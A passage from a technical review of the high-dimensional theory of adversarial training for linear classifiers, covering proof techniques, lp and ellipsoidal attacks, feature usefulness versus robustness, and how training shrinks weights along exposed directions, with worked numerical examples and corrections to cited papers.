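In adversarial training, unlike ordinary training, the loss contains the norm of the weights. Both proof routes treat this norm as a separate variable, tied to the weights by a constraint. Because the loss never falls when the shift grows, the constraint only needs to keep the norm at or below this variable. The problem therefore stays convex, and the constraint's multiplier, which becomes P̂, cannot be negative.

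Tanner and colleagues then use approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm for problems with large random matrices. In each round, it computes the scores of all examples from the current weights, moves each score as in the minimization over t above, and uses the pulls to update the weights. It recomputes P from the weights and P̂ from the pulls as it goes.

An ordinary iteration of this kind would be hard to analyse because the weights depend on the same examples that are used again in the next round. Message passing subtracts a correction from each score to cancel the example's own contribution from the previous round. The scores then stay Gaussian in the limit, and a few numbers are enough to track their distribution from round to round. This tracking is called state evolution, and Javanmard and Montanari proved it valid in 2013. Its fixed points are the solutions of the eight equations.

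With P and P̂ held fixed, adversarial training reduces to ordinary training with a shifted loss and an extra quadratic penalty, so a known theorem supplies six of the equations. The remaining two come from the conditions for the optimal P and P̂. The appendix gives an argument that the algorithm's output solves the training problem if the algorithm converges, but this does not prove that it converges. The appendix also derives the same result separately using the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous.

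Vilucchio and colleagues and Taheri and colleagues use Gordon's comparison theorem instead. The theorem concerns two problems. The first contains a random matrix G with independent Gaussian entries:

min over w, max over u: uᵀGw + ψ(w, u).

The second replaces the matrix with two Gaussian vectors g and h:

min over w, max over u: ‖w‖₂ gᵀu + ‖u‖₂ hᵀw + ψ(w, u).

If ψ is convex in w and concave in u, and both variables range over compact convex sets, then the probability that the first optimum differs from a number μ by more than t is at most twice the probability that the second one differs from μ by at least t. To show that the first optimum concentrates, it is therefore enough to show that the second does, which is much easier because w and u interact there only through their lengths.

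Adversarial training fits this form after two steps. The first gives each training score its own variable and ties it to w·xᵢ/√d with a multiplier uᵢ, which produces the product uᵀGw. The second is needed because the labels depend on the same random matrix through w⋆. Taheri and colleagues split Σ^(1/2)w into a part along Σ^(1/2)w⋆ and a part orthogonal to it. The labels are independent of the inputs in the orthogonal directions, so the comparison applies to that part. Optimizing over the directions of w and u leaves a problem in a few scalars, and setting its derivatives to zero gives equations like the ones above.

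Gordon's theorem compares optimal values, but the errors depend on the weights that attain them. One therefore restricts the minimization to weights whose m, q or P differs from the prediction by some fixed amount. If this restriction raises the minimum of the simpler problem, the probability that the trained weights lie in the restricted set vanishes.

### Other attacks and penalties

Vilucchio and colleagues extend the theory in two directions. The first covers ℓp attacks with p above 1, including p = ∞, combined with any convex penalty that is a sum over individual weights, such as Σⱼ|wⱼ|^r. The data have identity covariance and the true weights are independent draws from one distribution. P now stands for ‖w‖ₚ⋆^p⋆/d, and each trained weight behaves like the v that minimizes

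(χ̂/2)v² − (m̂w⋆ⱼ + √q̂ ηⱼ)v + λ|v|^r + P̂|v|^p⋆.

The attack thus acts on each weight like a second penalty, whose exponent comes from the dual norm. The case p = 1 is missing because its dual norm is the largest absolute weight, which is not a sum over features.

For this problem, the condition for the optimal P gives P̂ = (ε/p⋆)·α P^(−1/p) E[y f], where ε is scaled to keep the shift finite. The paper prints p⋆ instead of 1/p⋆. The two are equal for ℓ∞ attacks, where p⋆ = 1, but differ by a factor of four at p = 2.

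The second extension covers ellipsoidal attacks with a quadratic penalty ½wᵀRw for any positive definite R, whereas Tanner and colleagues penalized only the squared length of w. This adds the entries rⱼ to Hⱼ and makes it possible to compare penalties for a given attack. But the extension assumes that the attack has the same shape in training and at test time, so P also takes the place of A.

### ℓ∞ attacks on correlated features

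The result for ℓp attacks assumes identity covariance. In 2020, Taheri and colleagues had already analyzed ℓ∞ attacks for diagonal covariance matrices with unequal variances. Their theorem gives the limiting robust error in terms of the solution to a min-max problem over eight scalars. Three of these describe the classifier: the size of its component along the true weights, the size of the remaining component, and the training shift. These three carry the same information as m, q and P.

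Translated into the notation above, with half the squared length as penalty, the theorem implies that each weight behaves like

wⱼ = sign(bⱼ)·max(|bⱼ| − P̂, 0)/(λ + χ̂σⱼ), where bⱼ = m̂σⱼw⋆ⱼ + √(q̂σⱼ) ηⱼ.

A weight is nonzero only if its signal and noise together exceed the threshold P̂. The threshold is the same for all features, but bⱼ is typically larger for features with higher variance, so training drops low-variance features first.

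The derivation assumes that the coordinate axes are the eigenvectors of Σ. The minimization over w includes the quadratic term wᵀΣw and the ℓ1 norm that comes from the attack. The quadratic term is a sum over coordinates along the eigenvectors, and the ℓ1 norm is a sum over the original coordinates. If the two sets of axes are the same, the problem splits into d one-dimensional problems. Otherwise it does not split in either coordinate system, because rotating a vector generally changes its ℓ1 norm. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees raises its ℓ1 norm from 1 to about 1.41.

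The coupling appears in a two-feature example that minimizes ½wᵀΣw − 1.2w₁ − 0.7w₂ + 0.4‖w‖₁, with both variances equal to 1. If the features are uncorrelated, the solution is (0.8, 0.3). If their correlation is 0.5, it is (0.8, 0), because the first weight accounts for part of the second one's contribution. With correlated features, whether a weight is zero depends on the other weights, so no formula that treats each coordinate separately can give the solution.

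For a general covariance, Taheri and colleagues keep the minimization over all d weights and assume that its optimal value, divided by d, converges to a limit for every choice of the constants in the problem. Given that limit, the same problem over eight scalars describes the classifier. The limit generally has no formula, so this version predicts errors only for covariances for which the limit can be computed.

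Euclidean attacks avoid the difficulty because rotations preserve length, and Taheri and colleagues state their ℓ2 theorem for any positive definite Σ. They also say that the prediction depends on the true weights only through their total size. The formula for m above contradicts this when the variances differ, because it weights each w⋆ⱼ² by σⱼ²/Hⱼ and so depends on how the true weights are distributed across directions. Their formula averages over the eigenvalues alone, which is correct when the squared true weights have the same average at every variance, but not when, for example, the true weights are larger in high-variance directions.

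### Simulations

Besides the checks by Tanner and colleagues and by Taheri and colleagues, Vilucchio and colleagues trained classifiers with 1,000 features and plotted the mean and spread of 10 runs next to the predictions. The simulated points follow the predicted curves for ℓ∞ attacks with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties and for ellipsoidal attacks at three strengths.

These curves extend to very small sample ratios. At α = 0.01, a problem with 1,000 features has ten training examples, so the averages that define q̂ and P̂ have only ten terms. Single runs can therefore lie far from the limit even though d is large.

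### Gaussian inputs

The proofs assume Gaussian inputs for both the training matrix and the scores of test points. Universality results for training without an attacker allow other inputs with the same covariance, because a score is a sum of many small contributions and is therefore approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

This reasoning requires weights spread over many features. Suppose the labels depend on one feature and the classifier uses only that feature. If the feature is standard Gaussian, an ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.5 can flip the predictions for 38% of the points. If the feature instead takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, its mean and variance are the same, but the attacker cannot flip any predictions because every point is at distance 1 from the boundary.

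Taheri and colleagues tested universality in a mixture model by replacing the Gaussian noise with random signs. The standard and robust errors after ℓ∞ training matched the Gaussian predictions. They conjecture that the same formulas hold for all sub-Gaussian inputs, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

There is some reason to expect universality under attack too. With P and P̂ fixed, adversarial training is ordinary training with a modified loss and penalty, which is the kind of problem the existing proofs address. But P and P̂ depend on the data, and none of these papers proves that the argument still holds when they do.

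### Shared eigenvectors

Vilucchio and colleagues assume that Σ, the attack matrix and the penalty matrix have the same eigenvectors. Tanner and colleagues state their theorem without this assumption and use the diagonal entries of D in the eigenbasis of Σ. But their sums are exact only if the off-diagonal entries are zero, because the weights depend on the inverse of the full matrix H = λR + χ̂Σ + P̂D, and the diagonal entries of that inverse generally differ from the reciprocals of H's diagonal entries. For example, if H has diagonal entries 2 and 4 and off-diagonal entries 0.9, the first diagonal entry of its inverse is 0.556, while the sums would use 0.5.

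In matrix form, the equations hold whether or not Σ and D share eigenvectors. Two examples are m = m̂ w⋆ᵀΣH⁻¹Σw⋆/d and χ = tr(ΣH⁻¹)/d. When Σ is the identity and the penalty is a squared length, a shared eigenbasis always exists, because every basis is an eigenbasis of Σ and one can choose that of D.

Tanner and colleagues also require the attack and defence matrices to be independent of w⋆. This is unnecessary with shared eigenvectors, because the sums combine each direction's squared true weight with its matrix entries and so account for any relation between them.

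### Labels from a linear score

Tanner and colleagues' theorem allows the label to have any distribution given the true score w⋆·x/√d. Changing this distribution changes the average over labels in the first group of equations and the formulas for the errors, but not the second group. The theory excludes labels that depend on the input in any other way.

Excluding nonlinear labels can matter a great deal. If the label is the sign of the product of two features, replacing x by −x preserves the label but reverses the prediction of every linear classifier. Every linear classifier therefore has a standard error of exactly 50%, and there is no vector w⋆ against which to measure alignment. Smaller departures from linearity leave some linear signal to learn, but the equations above would need extra terms to describe them.

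### Spectra that converge

The equations describe the limit as d grows, so the joint distribution of variances, matrix entries and true weights must converge. Taheri and colleagues also assume that the eigenvalues of Σ stay between two fixed positive bounds. Both conditions hold when the features fall into groups whose shares of the total stay constant.

The equations become uninformative in the high-dimensional limit when the variances follow a power law. Tanner and colleagues propose such a spectrum, σⱼ = j^(−β) with β > 1, as a model of natural images. With β = 1.5, only the first 21 variances exceed 0.01, which is 2.1% of the directions for d = 1,000 and 0.0021% for d = 1,000,000. As d grows, the distribution of variances collapses to zero. At a fixed d, one can still evaluate the sums in the equations, and the result may be an accurate approximation, but the theorem does not guarantee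 it.

Without a penalty, the equations also require the training loss to have a finite minimizer. The logistic loss has none if the training set is robustly separable, which Taheri and colleagues define as some w leaving every example with a margin of at least 1 after the attack. They conjecture that there is a threshold ratio of examples to features below which the training set is robustly separable and above which the scalar problem has a solution. Earlier work places the threshold without an attacker above two examples per feature. An attack can only lower it, because robust separability is stricter than ordinary separability.

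## Useful features and robust features

The equations for the trained classifier depend on the variance, attack entry and true weight of each direction. These quantities determine a feature's usefulness, which is how much information it gives about the label, and its robustness, which is how much of that information remains under attack. The distinction between usefulness and robustness comes from earlier work on image classifiers.

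### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are each Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but the average of the weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. At η = 3/√d, the sign of this average is right more than 99% of the time.

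Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η. The attacker can then move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so the average of the weak features predicts the wrong label as reliably as it predicted the right one. With 10,000 weak features, this requires changing each by 0.06, a change that would hardly affect the strong feature's values of ±1.

Any classifier, linear or not, with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). An attacked example with label y and a correct strong feature looks exactly like an ordinary example with label −y and an incorrect strong feature. A very accurate classifier gets nearly all of those ordinary examples right, so it gets nearly all of the attacked ones wrong. At p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

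Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the features a linear classifier uses depend on how it is trained. With unlimited data and weak features of slightly larger mean, a support vector machine has over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, both accuracies equal p.

### Usefulness and robustness of any feature

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) turned the example into general definitions. A feature is any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Its usefulness is the average of y f(x), and its robust usefulness is the average of the lowest value of y f(x + δ) that an allowed perturbation δ can produce. A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly positive and its robust usefulness is negative.

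"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tests whether image classifiers rely on useful but non-robust features, which help predict the class but can be made misleading by small changes to the image. Ilyas et al. slightly altered each training image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. A new network trained on these images with random target classes classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. When the target class depended on the true class, so that robust features pointed to the wrong answer, the accuracy was 43.7%, still far above the 10% expected from random guessing.

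So some non-robust features carry real information about the labels. But the experiment doesn't establish that all adversarial examples exploit such features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that don't "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots of a particular set of model weights.

In the Gaussian model, both definitions reduce to quantities we already have. Let f be the classifier's output O, which has variance one. Then

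usefulness of O = √(2/π)·ϑ_τ

robust usefulness of O = √(2/π)·ϑ_τ − εu,

where ϑ_τ is the alignment reduced for label noise and u is the exposure. A useful, non-robust classifier is therefore one that is well aligned with w⋆ but highly exposed.

The closest counterpart of adversarial bugs is the noise that a finite training set leaves in the weights. If Σ and V are the identity and the alignment is 0.9, 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the squared reach of the attack comes from the part of w orthogonal to w⋆. Perturbations along this part change the prediction but not the true score. The restricted attacker of Vilucchio and colleagues can make only these perturbations.

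Robust usefulness is an average margin, not an accuracy. Raising ϑ_τ by a small amount δ always improves it as much as lowering εu by 0.80δ. For the robust error at εu = 0.5, the equivalent reduction in εu is 0.71δ at ϑ_τ = 0.8 and only 0.43δ at ϑ_τ = 0.95. Robust usefulness therefore gives too much weight to alignment when the classifier is already close to w⋆.

### The measures of the exact model

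Tanner and colleagues apply the definitions to the true score itself:

U = E[y w⋆·x]/√d

R = E[min over allowed δ of y w⋆·(x + δ)]/√d.

To evaluate U, recall that y is the sign of the label signal, whose variance is ρ + τ². Given the signal, the expected true score is the fraction ρ/(ρ + τ²) of it, and the mean absolute value of the signal is √(2/π)·√(ρ + τ²). The worst perturbation lowers every margin by the same amount, so

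U = √(2/π)·ρ/√(ρ + τ²)

R = U − ε√a, with a = w⋆ᵀVw⋆/d.

Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, Tanner and colleagues do not rescale the feature to variance one. Without label noise, doubling w⋆ leaves every label unchanged but doubles both U and R. The sizes of U and R are therefore meaningful only relative to √ρ, or when comparing problems with the same noise level τ.

### The block feature model

The block feature model of Tanner and colleagues divides the d features into blocks. Features in the same block share a variance ψ, an attack entry v, a defence entry and a label weight t, which is the average squared true weight in the block.

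The matrices Σ, V and D are diagonal and constant within each block. In the paper, Δ denotes the defence entries and Υ the attack entries. One sentence describes them the other way round, but the definitions of the matrices and the theorem on the limiting errors confirm the first reading.

If a block contains a share φ of all features, it contributes φψt to ρ and φvt to a. Its own usefulness and robustness count only its part of the score:

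U_block = √(2/π)·φψt/√(ρ + τ²)

R_block = U_block − ε√(φvt).

The blocks' usefulness values add up to U, but their robustness values add up to less than R, because each R_block is calculated with the attacker's entire budget spent on that block. An attacker facing all the blocks must divide the budget among them.

This can make a feature look much worse alone than it is in combination with others. For example, suppose the covariance is the identity, the attack is ℓ2 with ε = 0.2, the labels are noiseless, the true weights are ±1, and every feature is its own block. Each feature then has usefulness 0.80/d and robustness 0.80/d − 0.2/√d. With 16 or more features, the individual robustness is negative, so dropping features on that basis would remove all of them. But together the features have robustness 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, however many there are.

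An ℓ∞ attacker has a separate budget for every feature, so in this case the features' individual robustness values add up. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, each weak feature has usefulness η and robustness η − 2η = −η, so the damage grows as more of them are combined.

### One block

With a single block and attack entry 1, ρ equals ψt and a equals t. Usefulness is then √(2/π)·ψt/√(ψt + τ²), which depends on the variance and the label weight only through their product. Without label noise, dividing R = √(2ψt/π) − ε√t by U = √(2ψt/π) gives the share of usefulness that survives the attack:

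R/U = 1 − ε√(π/(2ψ)).

The label weight cancels because it scales the true score and the attack's effect on that score equally. A larger variance, however, spreads the inputs out without letting the attacker move them further.

The table applies these formulas at ε = 0.2. The errors are for label noise τ = 0.05 in the limit of infinite data, where the trained weights point along w⋆. This noise lowers U and R by at most about 0.001.

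| ψ | t | U | R | R/U | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 65% | 1.59% | 20.68% | 22.27% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 82% | 1.59% | 9.66% | 11.25% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.31 | 82% | 0.80% | 10.45% | 11.25% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.60 | 1.03 | 65% | 0.80% | 21.47% | 22.27% |

Moving from (0.5, 2) to (2, 0.5) leaves usefulness unchanged and halves the robust error. Moving from (2, 0.5) to (2, 2) doubles both U and R but leaves the robust error the same to two decimals. The higher usefulness halves the standard error, but almost all of the corrected points lie so close to the boundary that the attacker can still flip them.

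R alone can also rank blocks in the wrong order. It is higher for (0.5, 8) than for (2, 0.5), although the robust error for (0.5, 8) is twice as large. The ratio R/U ranks them correctly because, without noise and with w = w⋆, it equals 1 − √(π/2)·εu, and the exposure u determines the robust error at perfect alignment.

### Learning curves

Tanner and colleagues plotted the three errors against the sample ratio α for blocks with low and high usefulness and robustness, including the first three in the table. They used the logistic loss, a penalty strength of 0.001 and the same ε and τ as above.

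Robust error consists mostly of standard errors when there are few training examples and mostly of boundary errors when there are many. The standard error levels off at a value that depends mainly on usefulness, and the boundary error levels off at one that depends mainly on robustness.

The one-block formulas explain this pattern. Because Σ and V are both multiples of the identity, every classifier has the same exposure, √(v/ψ), so more data changes only the alignment. For ψ = 2 and t = 0.5, a classifier with alignment 0.5 has a standard error of 33% and a boundary error of 6%. As the alignment rises to 1, the standard error falls to 1.6% and the boundary error rises to 9.7%.

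The curves for different training strengths ε_t also converge as α grows. Tanner and colleagues prove that for a single block, the errors of adversarial and ordinary training differ by at most a constant divided by α. All directions in that block have the same variance and the same defence entry, so adversarial training shrinks all weights by the same factor, which changes no prediction. Only the sampling noise in the weights remains, and its variance relative to the signal falls like 1/α.

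They state this for every ε_t ≥ 0, but it holds only up to a limit on ε_t. When the weights are small, the average training loss falls in proportion to their average margin after the attack. If no direction has a positive average margin after the attack, w = 0 minimizes the loss and training returns no classifier. With unlimited data, low noise and defence entry 1, this happens once ε_t exceeds √(2ψ/π), which is 0.56 for ψ = 0.5 and 1.13 for ψ = 2. R, computed with ε_t in place of ε, reaches zero at these same values.

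### Bounds on the two errors

Usefulness limits how low the standard error can be. Tanner and colleagues give the bound

standard error ≥ (1/π)·arccos(√(π/(2ρ))·U).

Substituting the formula for U reduces the argument of the arccosine to 1/√(1 + τ²/ρ), the value of ϑ_τ at perfect alignment. The right-hand side is therefore the standard error of w⋆. If the labels are noiseless, this error is zero for any U.

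They also give an upper bound on the boundary error, but the printed expression is always negative, so it cannot bound a probability. A correct one follows from the fact that the boundary error rises with both alignment and exposure. Set the alignment to 1 and the exposure to its largest possible value B, which is the maximum of √(vⱼ/σⱼ) over directions when Σ and V share eigenvectors:

boundary error ≤ ∫₀^(εB) 2φ(ν)Φ(ν√ρ/τ) dν.

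Without noise, the right-hand side is 2Φ(εB) − 1. For a single block, every classifier has exposure B, and εB equals (U − R)/√ρ. The bound then depends on how much usefulness the attack destroys, and classifiers reach it as the amount of data grows without bound. The paper's appendix has a similar expression for the limit of integration, but multiplies it by an extra ε, which U − R already contains.

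With several blocks, the bound is no longer a reliable measure of robustness, because the most exposed direction determines B even if the labels do not depend on it. For two blocks of equal size with variances 4 and 0.25, label weights and attack entries of 1, noiseless labels and ε = 0.2, the bound is 31%, while the boundary error of w⋆ is 11%.

### Finding robust features in images

Tanner and colleagues also looked for robust features in two image datasets. They trained a linear classifier on the principal components of the images, computed a robustness value for each component, and called components above a cutoff robust. They then restricted the attacker to one group of components at a time.

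| Dataset | No attack | Robust components only | Non-robust components only | All components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 22.25% | 22.30% | 26.45% | 26.45% |
| FashionMNIST, odd against even classes | 3.96% | 4.27% | 5.95% | 6.35% |

Attacks on the non-robust components account for nearly all of the additional errors, but Tanner and colleagues chose the cutoff by hand so that these components would explain most of the boundary error. As printed, their formula also subtracts the same attack term from every component, so it ranks components by usefulness alone. The experiment shows that one group of principal components can account for most of a linear classifier's vulnerability on these images, but not that the robustness measure can be used to identify that group without a hand-picked cutoff.

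### When the most accurate direction is also the most robust

The classifier w⋆ always has the lowest standard error. If V = κΣ for some number κ, every classifier has the same exposure, so w⋆ also has the lowest robust error at every attack strength. The simplest case is isotropic data, where all variances are equal, under an ℓ2 attack. In Vilucchio and colleagues' theorem for identity covariance, equal exposure corresponds to P = q at p = 2, so the upper limit of the boundary-error integral is ε for every classifier.

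In the block feature model, V = κΣ means that attack entry and variance have the same ratio in every block. The share of usefulness that survives in a block is then

R_block/U_block = 1 − ε√(πκ(ρ + τ²)/(2φψt)),

which rises with φψt, and so does U_block. The more useful block is always the one that keeps the larger share, so ranking blocks by usefulness and by surviving share gives the same order.

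For one particular w⋆ to be optimal, V need not be proportional to Σ, but no small tilt of w⋆ can lower its exposure to first order. This requires Vw⋆ = κΣw⋆, where κ is now the squared exposure of w⋆. If V and Σ share eigenvectors, this means that all directions the labels depend on have the same ratio vⱼ/σⱼ.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it places no restriction on directions that the labels ignore. Suppose one of these directions has a ratio r below κ. Move a small share s of the output variance onto it. The squared alignment falls from 1 to 1 − s, and the squared exposure falls from κ to κ − s(κ − r). Both changes are of first order in s, so either can win. Inserting them into the derivatives of the robust error shows that the move lowers it when

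1 − r/κ > kφ(kεu)/(εuΦ(kεu)),

where u = √κ and k = √ρ/τ. Without label noise the right-hand side is zero, so any less exposed direction helps, even though it contains no information about the label.

For example, suppose the labels depend only on directions with variance 1, the remaining directions have variance 4, and the attack is ℓ2 with ε = 0.5. Then Vw⋆ = Σw⋆, so the necessary condition holds. With noiseless labels, w⋆ has a robust error of 38.3%. A classifier that takes 7% of its output variance from the uninformative directions has a higher standard error, 8.5% instead of zero, but a lower robust error, 37.6%. Almost all the points it newly misclassifies were already within the attacker's reach, and the extra variance moves other points out of reach. If the label noise is as large as the signal, τ² = ρ, the right-hand side is 1.02 and the left-hand side is 0.75, and w⋆ remains the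 best classifier at this attack strength.

As ε grows, the right-hand side tends to zero for any noise level, so a less exposed direction eventually lowers the robust error. Therefore w⋆ has the lowest robust error at every attack strength exactly when it has both the highest alignment and the lowest exposure. This holds for every possible w⋆ only if V is proportional to Σ.

Under an ℓ2 attack, the directions with the largest variance are the least exposed. So when the variances differ, the most accurate direction is also the most robust at every attack strength only if the labels depend on the highest-variance directions alone. Ilyas and colleagues found a related effect in a Gaussian mixture, with an attacker penalized for large perturbations. The attack raises the loss by an amount proportional to the sum of (Cσⱼ/(Cσⱼ − 1))² − 1 over all directions, where σⱼ is the variance in direction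 j and C is the penalty coefficient. Each term is a convex function of the variance, so for a fixed total variance the loss increases least when all variances are equal.

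## Which directions adversarial training protects

The best classifier for a known attack keeps most of its weight on the directions least exposed to that attack. Adversarial training uses only labelled examples and an assumed attack shape, but the equations for the trained classifier show that it shrinks the weights in the same pattern when the sample ratio α is large.

### The shrinkage factor

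The trained weight along direction i behaves like

(m̂ψᵢw⋆ᵢ + √(q̂ψᵢ) ηᵢ) / (λ + χ̂ψᵢ + P̂Dᵢ),

where ψᵢ is the variance of the data, Dᵢ the defence entry and ηᵢ the sampling noise. The hatted numbers add up the pulls of the training examples, so for large α they all grow in proportion to α. Write m̂ = αm̂₀, and likewise for the others. The signal part then stays the same size as α grows, while the noise part shrinks like 1/√α. A fixed penalty also stops mattering. To keep its influence, it has to grow with the data as λ = αλ′. In the limit,

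wᵢ = m̂₀ · ψᵢ/(λ′ + χ̂₀ψᵢ + P̂₀Dᵢ) · w⋆ᵢ.

Tanner and colleagues derive the same limit in matrix form. The number χ̂₀ is the average curvature of the loss at the reduced margins, and P̂₀ is ε_t/√P times the loss's average downward slope. Both are positive for the logistic loss whenever ε_t > 0.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by ψᵢ turns the factor into 1/(χ̂₀ + (λ′ + P̂₀Dᵢ)/ψᵢ). Training therefore shrinks the classifier's weight along a direction most when the variance ψᵢ is low and the defence entry Dᵢ is high. "Protecting" a direction means that the classifier relies on it less, so the attacker gains less by perturbing it.

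Without an attacker or a growing penalty, the factor is the same for every direction, and training recovers the direction of w⋆. The same happens if D is proportional to Σ. The defence is then strongest in the directions where the data vary most, so it shrinks all weights equally and gives no protection, however large ε_t is.

If the penalty is negligible and D = V, the weights are proportional to w⋆ᵢ/(1 + γvᵢ/ψᵢ), where γ = P̂₀/χ̂₀. This is the best direction (bΣ + cV)⁻¹Σw⋆ with c/b = γ. For the logistic loss, γ moves continuously from zero to infinity as ε_t rises from zero to the point where the weights vanish. So, given unlimited data, training at some strength produces the best classifier for any attack where that classifier has a positive b, but no strength does if b is negative.

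### One block

For a single block, adversarial training changes only the sampling noise in the weights, which enters the errors through the alignment:

ϑ² = 1/(1 + q̂/(m̂²ρ)).

The ratio q̂/(m̂²ρ) falls like 1/α, so adversarial training brings no lasting benefit here.

The bound of order 1/α on the difference between adversarial and ordinary training requires some label noise. At large α, q̂/(m̂²ρ) is about c/α. With noise τ, the standard error exceeds its limit by about c√ρ/(2πτα). Without noise, the standard error is about √(c/α)/π, which falls only like 1/√α. Because c depends on ε_t for most losses, the difference between adversarial and ordinary training then also falls only like 1/√α for those losses.

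The linear loss g(t) = −t has c = π/2 for noiseless labels, which gives a standard error of 4.0% at α = 100 and 2.0% at α = 400. The robust error converges much faster, because near perfect alignment almost all the remaining mistakes lie within the attacker's reach anyway. At ε = 0.2 and unit variance, it is 0.23 percentage points above its limit of 15.9% at α = 100 and 0.001 points above at α = 400. For this loss, c does not depend on ε_t, so in a single block adversarial training makes no difference at any α, as long as it returns a classifier.

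### Two blocks

Consider an example with two blocks of equal size, variances of 5 and 0.2, equal label weights, noiseless labels and an attack entry of 1 in both blocks. The low-variance block contributes only 3.8% of the variance of the true score, but an attacker can shift the score of w⋆ as much through this block as through the other.

Training can now change the errors permanently, because the two blocks have different shrinkage factors. Only their ratio s matters, which is the share of the true weight that the weak block keeps relative to the strong one. Inserting it into the definitions gives

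ϑ = (5 + 0.2s)/√(5.2(5 + 0.2s²)), u = √((1 + s²)/(5 + 0.2s²)).

| Weak block keeps | Alignment | Exposure | Standard error | Robust error, ε = 0.2 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all of its weight | 1 | 0.620 | 0% | 9.87% | 24.35% |
| half | 0.995 | 0.498 | 3.11% | 8.55% | 19.66% |
| nothing | 0.981 | 0.447 | 6.28% | 10.47% | 18.70% |

Halving the weak block's weight lowers the robust error at both attack strengths. Removing the block gives a higher error than leaving its weight unchanged at ε = 0.2, but the lowest error of the three options at ε = 0.5. The exact optimum is 57% of the original weight at ε = 0.2, with a robust error of 8.51%, and 16% at ε = 0.5, with a robust error of 18.42%.

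### How far training shrinks the weak block

The value of s that training produces depends on the loss. For the exponential loss g(t) = e^(−t), we can work it out almost by hand, because with unlimited data and noiseless labels the average training loss has a closed form:

2 exp(ε_t√P + q/2) Φ(−m/√ρ).

Setting the gradient of its logarithm to zero gives w ∝ (Σ + γD)⁻¹Σw⋆, where γ = ε_t/√P. Because P depends on the weights, γ must still be found by solving one equation.

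With a uniform defence, training at ε_t = 0.2 keeps 83% of the weak block's weight, and training at ε_t = 0.5 keeps 39%. Both are well above the optimum for an attack of the same strength. Reaching the optimum requires training against a stronger attack than the real one, with ε_t of about 0.36 for ε = 0.2 and about 0.89 for ε = 0.5. These values are specific to the exponential loss, but there is no general reason for ε_t = ε to be optimal, because training minimizes a smooth loss rather than the robust error.

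### Where to put the defence

Tanner and colleagues compared three defence matrices on two blocks with these variances and label weights. One matrix has entries twice as large on the robust (high-variance) block as on the non-robust block, one is uniform, and one has entries twice as large on the non-robust block. They used a uniform attack with ε = 0.2, logistic loss and label noise of 0.05.

In the curves, each defence approaches a different error as α grows. Defences that favour the non-robust block more have higher standard error and lower boundary error, but their robust error does not consistently rise or fall.

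The exponential loss gives the same pattern. In the table, the labels are noiseless, the data are unlimited, the attack has ε = 0.2 and the defence entries average 1.

| ε_t | Defence favours | Weak block keeps | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | robust block | 89% | 0.70% | 8.66% | 9.37% |
| 0.2 | neither | 83% | 1.08% | 8.03% | 9.11% |
| 0.2 | non-robust block | 76% | 1.46% | 7.41% | 8.87% |
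| 0.5 | robust block | 52% | 2.98% | 5.55% | 8.53% |
| 0.5 | neither | 39% | 3.80% | 4.97% | 8.77% |
| 0.5 | non-robust block | 30% | 4.39% | 4.67% | 9.06% |

At ε_t = 0.2, all three classifiers keep more than the optimal 57%, so the defence that shrinks the weak block most performs best. At ε_t = 0.5, they all keep less than 57%, and the ranking reverses. Against a stronger attack with ε = 0.5, the last three classifiers have robust errors of 19.8%, 19.0% and 18.6%, so defending the non-robust block is best again.

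The choices of D and ε_t can partly substitute for each other. With two blocks and a negligible penalty, the classifier's direction depends only on s, and a uniform defence can reach any s between 0.04 and 1 by adjusting ε_t. This range includes the optimal s for both attack strengths, so a uniform defence with a well-chosen ε_t does as well as any other choice of D in this case. Tanner and colleagues also recommend the uniform defence, because it mainly affects the non-robust features without having to target them specifically.

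With variances of 5 and 0.2 and equal label weights, the first block is 25 times as useful as the second, although they call the two equally useful in their caption. Equal usefulness would need label weights in the ratio 1 to 25, and shrinking the second block would then reduce accuracy much more.

### Training with a one-step attack

Tanner and colleagues repeated the comparison with the fast gradient method, which approximates the worst perturbation by a single gradient step and is common for neural networks because it takes little compute. With this attack, the margin shrinks by ε_t wᵀDw/(√d‖w‖₂) instead of ε_t√(wᵀDw)/√d. The curves look similar to the earlier ones, but the three defences differ more from one another.

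The gradient of the new term explains the larger differences. Up to a common factor, it acts like the exact attack with each entry Dᵢ replaced by 2Dᵢ − D̄. Here D̄ = wᵀDw/wᵀw is the average defence entry, weighted by the squared weights. For entries 4/3 and 2/3 and equal weights, D̄ is 1 and the effective entries are 5/3 and 1/3, so the one-step attack increases the ratio between the blocks from 2 to 5. For a uniform defence, the two attacks are identical.

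### The sign of the effect

Tanner and colleagues also give a proposition on the effect of moving the defence, for two blocks with ψ₁ > ψ₂, a uniform attack and unlimited data. As stated in the December 2024 version, moving defence from the second block to the first raises the standard error and lowers the boundary error. Since the first block is the robust one, this is the opposite of what their curves and the table above show.

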